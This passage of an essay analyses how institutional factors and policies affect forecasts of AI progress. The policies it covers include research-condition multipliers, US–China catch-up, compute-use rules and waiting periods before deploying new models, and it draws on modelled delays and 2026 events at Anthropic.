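At METR's growth rates up to 2029, gL is 0.69 and gC is 0.96. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ is about 0.69, which makes the denominator 0.80. Doubling θ is then worth 0.69/0.80 of a year, or about 10 months. Across the full ranges for α and ζ, it is worth 9 to 12 months.

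The same formula works for a sudden, lasting cut in researchers or compute. For example, halving the researchers multiplies research output by 0.5^α. The table also gives results with Douglas and Verstyuk's weights, 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, and METR's growth rates. (Douglas and Verstyuk use α for the weight on compute, while METR uses it for the weight on labour.) The effective compute columns use β = 0.65, the middle of METR's range.

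| Change | S, METR's weights | Effective compute, METR's weights | S, Douglas and Verstyuk's weights | Effective compute, Douglas and Verstyuk's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ doubles | 10 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 11 months earlier | 6 months earlier |
| Researchers fall by half | 2 months later | 1 month later | 9 months later | 5 months later |
| Compute falls by half | 7 months later | 8 months later | 2 months later | 5 months later |
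| Compute falls to a tenth | 24 months later | 26 months later | 7 months later | 17 months later |

The value of doubling θ hardly depends on which weights a forecaster uses. The choice of weights matters much more for rules on people and chips, though it affects estimates of effective compute less than estimates of the software level. Under Douglas and Verstyuk's weights, losing half the researchers sets effective compute back about as much as losing half the compute, because a company with fewer chips can't train as large a model, whatever its researchers discover.

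These figures show the full shift, which takes time to build up. If θ doubled tomorrow, the software level would be about 7 months ahead after one year and 9 months ahead after two. The formula also treats labour and compute as easy to substitute for each other. The AI Futures Model makes them slightly harder to substitute, according to METR, but that would add only about a month to the two years lost when compute falls to a tenth.

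The growth rate of inputs matters more. Doubling θ is worth about 17 months at the slower rates METR assumes for 2030, and it is worth about four years at the rates METR assumes for 2058. The slower a company's inputs grow, the longer it takes to make up for poor research conditions by buying more inputs.

The speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues calculated already makes the assumption of a constant f out of date. Letting f vary changes little in METR's equation, because doubling θ is still worth between 9 and 10 months even when AI does nearly all the tasks. But the equation leaves out the possibility that AI systems become better than people at choosing experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste.

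A cruder rule covers that possibility. If θ falls to a fraction m of its current value while researchers and compute keep growing, any milestone is delayed by at most (1/m − 1) times the time remaining. So a 20 per cent fall in θ delays a milestone one year away by at most three months, however fast AI speeds up its own development.

### Separate paths for each country

A single multiplier can't show which country is ahead or how soon another would take the lead. For that, a model needs separate values of L, C, θ and S for each country, and a number for how much the countries learn from each other. The frontier is then the highest effective compute any of them has reached.

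The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* can supply this number. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If Chinese companies working alone need twelve months to make four to eight months of progress, they would be working at a third to two-thirds of their present speed.

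Suppose that Chinese companies would progress at half speed, that they are six months behind, and that American companies stop for two years. Chinese companies would catch up after one year and make another six months' worth of progress in the second. The frontier would then be 18 months behind the forecast, while a model of only the leading American company would put it 24 months behind. Assuming half speed for years based on one rough estimate is bold, and the AI Futures Project considers it possible that the Chinese government would slow down too. But the example shows why a rule in one country delays the frontier less per month the longer it lasts.

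The gaps between companies are smaller than the gap between countries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An order against one company can therefore delay the frontier by a few months at most, if a competitor isn't affected.

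Separate paths also help in assessing policies that aim to change the gap. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, help for American companies against distillation, and more electricity for American data centres. The first lowers C in China, the second reduces how much Chinese companies learn, and the third raises C in the United States. A model of the world as a whole could show the first two only as losses.

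The drawback is that estimates of China's compute are very uncertain and nobody has measured how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. Someone who forecasts only the date of the first superhuman AI researcher, and expects it in 2027 at an American company, would add many guesses and improve the forecast very little.

### Compute limits and waiting periods

A forecaster can also simulate a rule directly. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require AI companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them.

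Such a rule fits easily into METR's equation as a cut in C. If a company had been using half of its compute for research and training (an invented figure), the rule would cut that compute to a fifth of its former level. Effective compute would eventually run about a year and a half behind the forecast.

Rules about the use of AI models in research are harder to translate into a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that legislation limit how fast AI can improve itself by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

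Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence.

| Rule or decision | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
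| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

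The delays are short because researchers keep working with the newest model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. By the later milestones, though, the delays are longer than the wait itself, probably because each generation of models is developed more slowly and then has to wait. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would gain much less time than that.

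The two sets of estimates agree, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they come from the same model. Another model can give a very different answer. If the AI systems in METR's equation were always 60 days behind the best available, the software level would eventually be only about two weeks behind where it would otherwise be. In that equation, AI does routine tasks while people remain the bottleneck, so using a slightly older model slows progress only a little. In the AI Futures Model, AI also takes over choosing experiments and finally the whole job.

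The effect of a waiting period therefore depends on how much of the research AI does, so no constant m can represent it. The AI Futures Project, which had suggested letting companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old, considers this dependence a political advantage. It pointed out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

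The effect of a waiting rule also depends on its wording. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait begin when the developer files a short fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, and the developer could keep training the model during it. A rule that also blocked further training would cause a longer delay, but annawang thinks it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only major releases would have a smaller effect.

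### A delayed training run and a suspended model

Two events in 2026 show that a decision can affect a company's products and the frontier differently. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

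Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, while Lifland's model converts it to a delay of two or three days. Both may be right, because Anthropic's next AI model will probably come out about six weeks late, but its researchers can keep running experiments and use what they learn when training starts. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which a forecaster would have to enter separately as a fall in L.

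The US government caused the other interruption. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and the company cut off all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

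The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

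The suspension did not lower the frontier, because the models stayed on Anthropic's computers. But a forecast of when the public can use a given capability would have been wrong by nearly three weeks. Anthropic also lost 19 days of sales of those models, though that is only about a twentieth of a year's sales. The order could have mattered more if officials had applied its wording to foreign researchers at Anthropic, who would then have had to work with older models.

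A forecaster could not have anticipated the order from any index of institutional quality. A model with explicit rules would have helped only if someone had thought of this rule. A forecaster could instead assign a yearly probability to such interruptions, but two unprecedented cases within two months are too few to estimate that probability.

### Which method suits which forecast

Explicit rules are the most useful of the three methods for forecasting the leading company's progress over the next one to three years. A multiplier adds little over that period. If a Superhuman AI Researcher were seven months away, a 20 per cent fall in θ would delay it by less than two months. A sudden rule could have a much larger effect. A pause, for example, would stop training altogether, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with little preparation.

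Simulations usually assume that companies obey the rules, but rules need enforcement. A company could get around a minimum for customer use by paying an outside customer to produce training data with its models and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and place auditors inside the companies. IFP thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how quickly AI research is changing, and it wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. A forecaster should simulate both full and partial compliance, and state capacity would help show which is more realistic.

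Separate paths suit questions about rival countries, such as whether export controls would widen the American lead or how long a pause could last before China caught up.

For forecasts that reach decades ahead, nobody can list the rules that will apply, so detailed paths for L and C soon become guesswork. A multiplier with a wide range for each leading country reflects this uncertainty better. Institutions that change slowly have time to do so over such a period, and the same change in θ causes a longer delay as the growth of compute slows. All this matters mainly if AI takes decades to automate its own research.

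### The case for a short model

METR's Thomas Kwa, who built the eight-parameter model, accepts that a more complex model can be more accurate, but argues that it is also more sensitive to its assumptions, easier to fit to noise and harder to understand. A new term is also hard to test on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives an example from the larger model that supports Kwa's concern. Its forecasters had used the time horizon to estimate when AI could replace programmers, although nobody knew which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would.

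Other assumptions can move the date much further than a plausible θ. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's work to separate two kinds of research taste. One is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale. The other is judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value, which is harder to check. If AI improves at both equally quickly, the model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the second one-sixth as fast, the date becomes February 2029. This 20-month difference is at least four times the delay from a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

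These are good reasons not to give institutions a parameter that the forecaster has to estimate, but much weaker reasons to leave out a multiplier that stays at 1 unless someone wants to test a scenario. Such a multiplier doesn't change the main forecast, can't fit noise, and shows readers that the forecast assumes constant institutions.

ronbodkin's result may itself depend partly on institutions. The post quotes an argument by Tom Reed that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a model of the frontier would have to include rules that keep AI out of hospitals or law firms, and neither METR's model nor the AI Futures Model does.

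### The pace of AI and the pace of its effects

The case for including institutions is much stronger in forecasts of what AI will do to society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, to use invented numbers, even instant discovery would only shorten the process from twelve years to eight. Getting drugs to patients any sooner would require changing the trials, for example by replacing some of them with computer simulation.

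Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument gives little reason to add institutions to a forecast of when companies will first build a given system. But it does give a strong reason not to treat that date as the date of a cure or of mass unemployment.

They disagree with most forecasters about how AI will automate AI research. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, companies will need human researchers for longer than the AI Futures Project expects, and rules about where those people may work and what they may publish will affect the frontier well into the 2030s.
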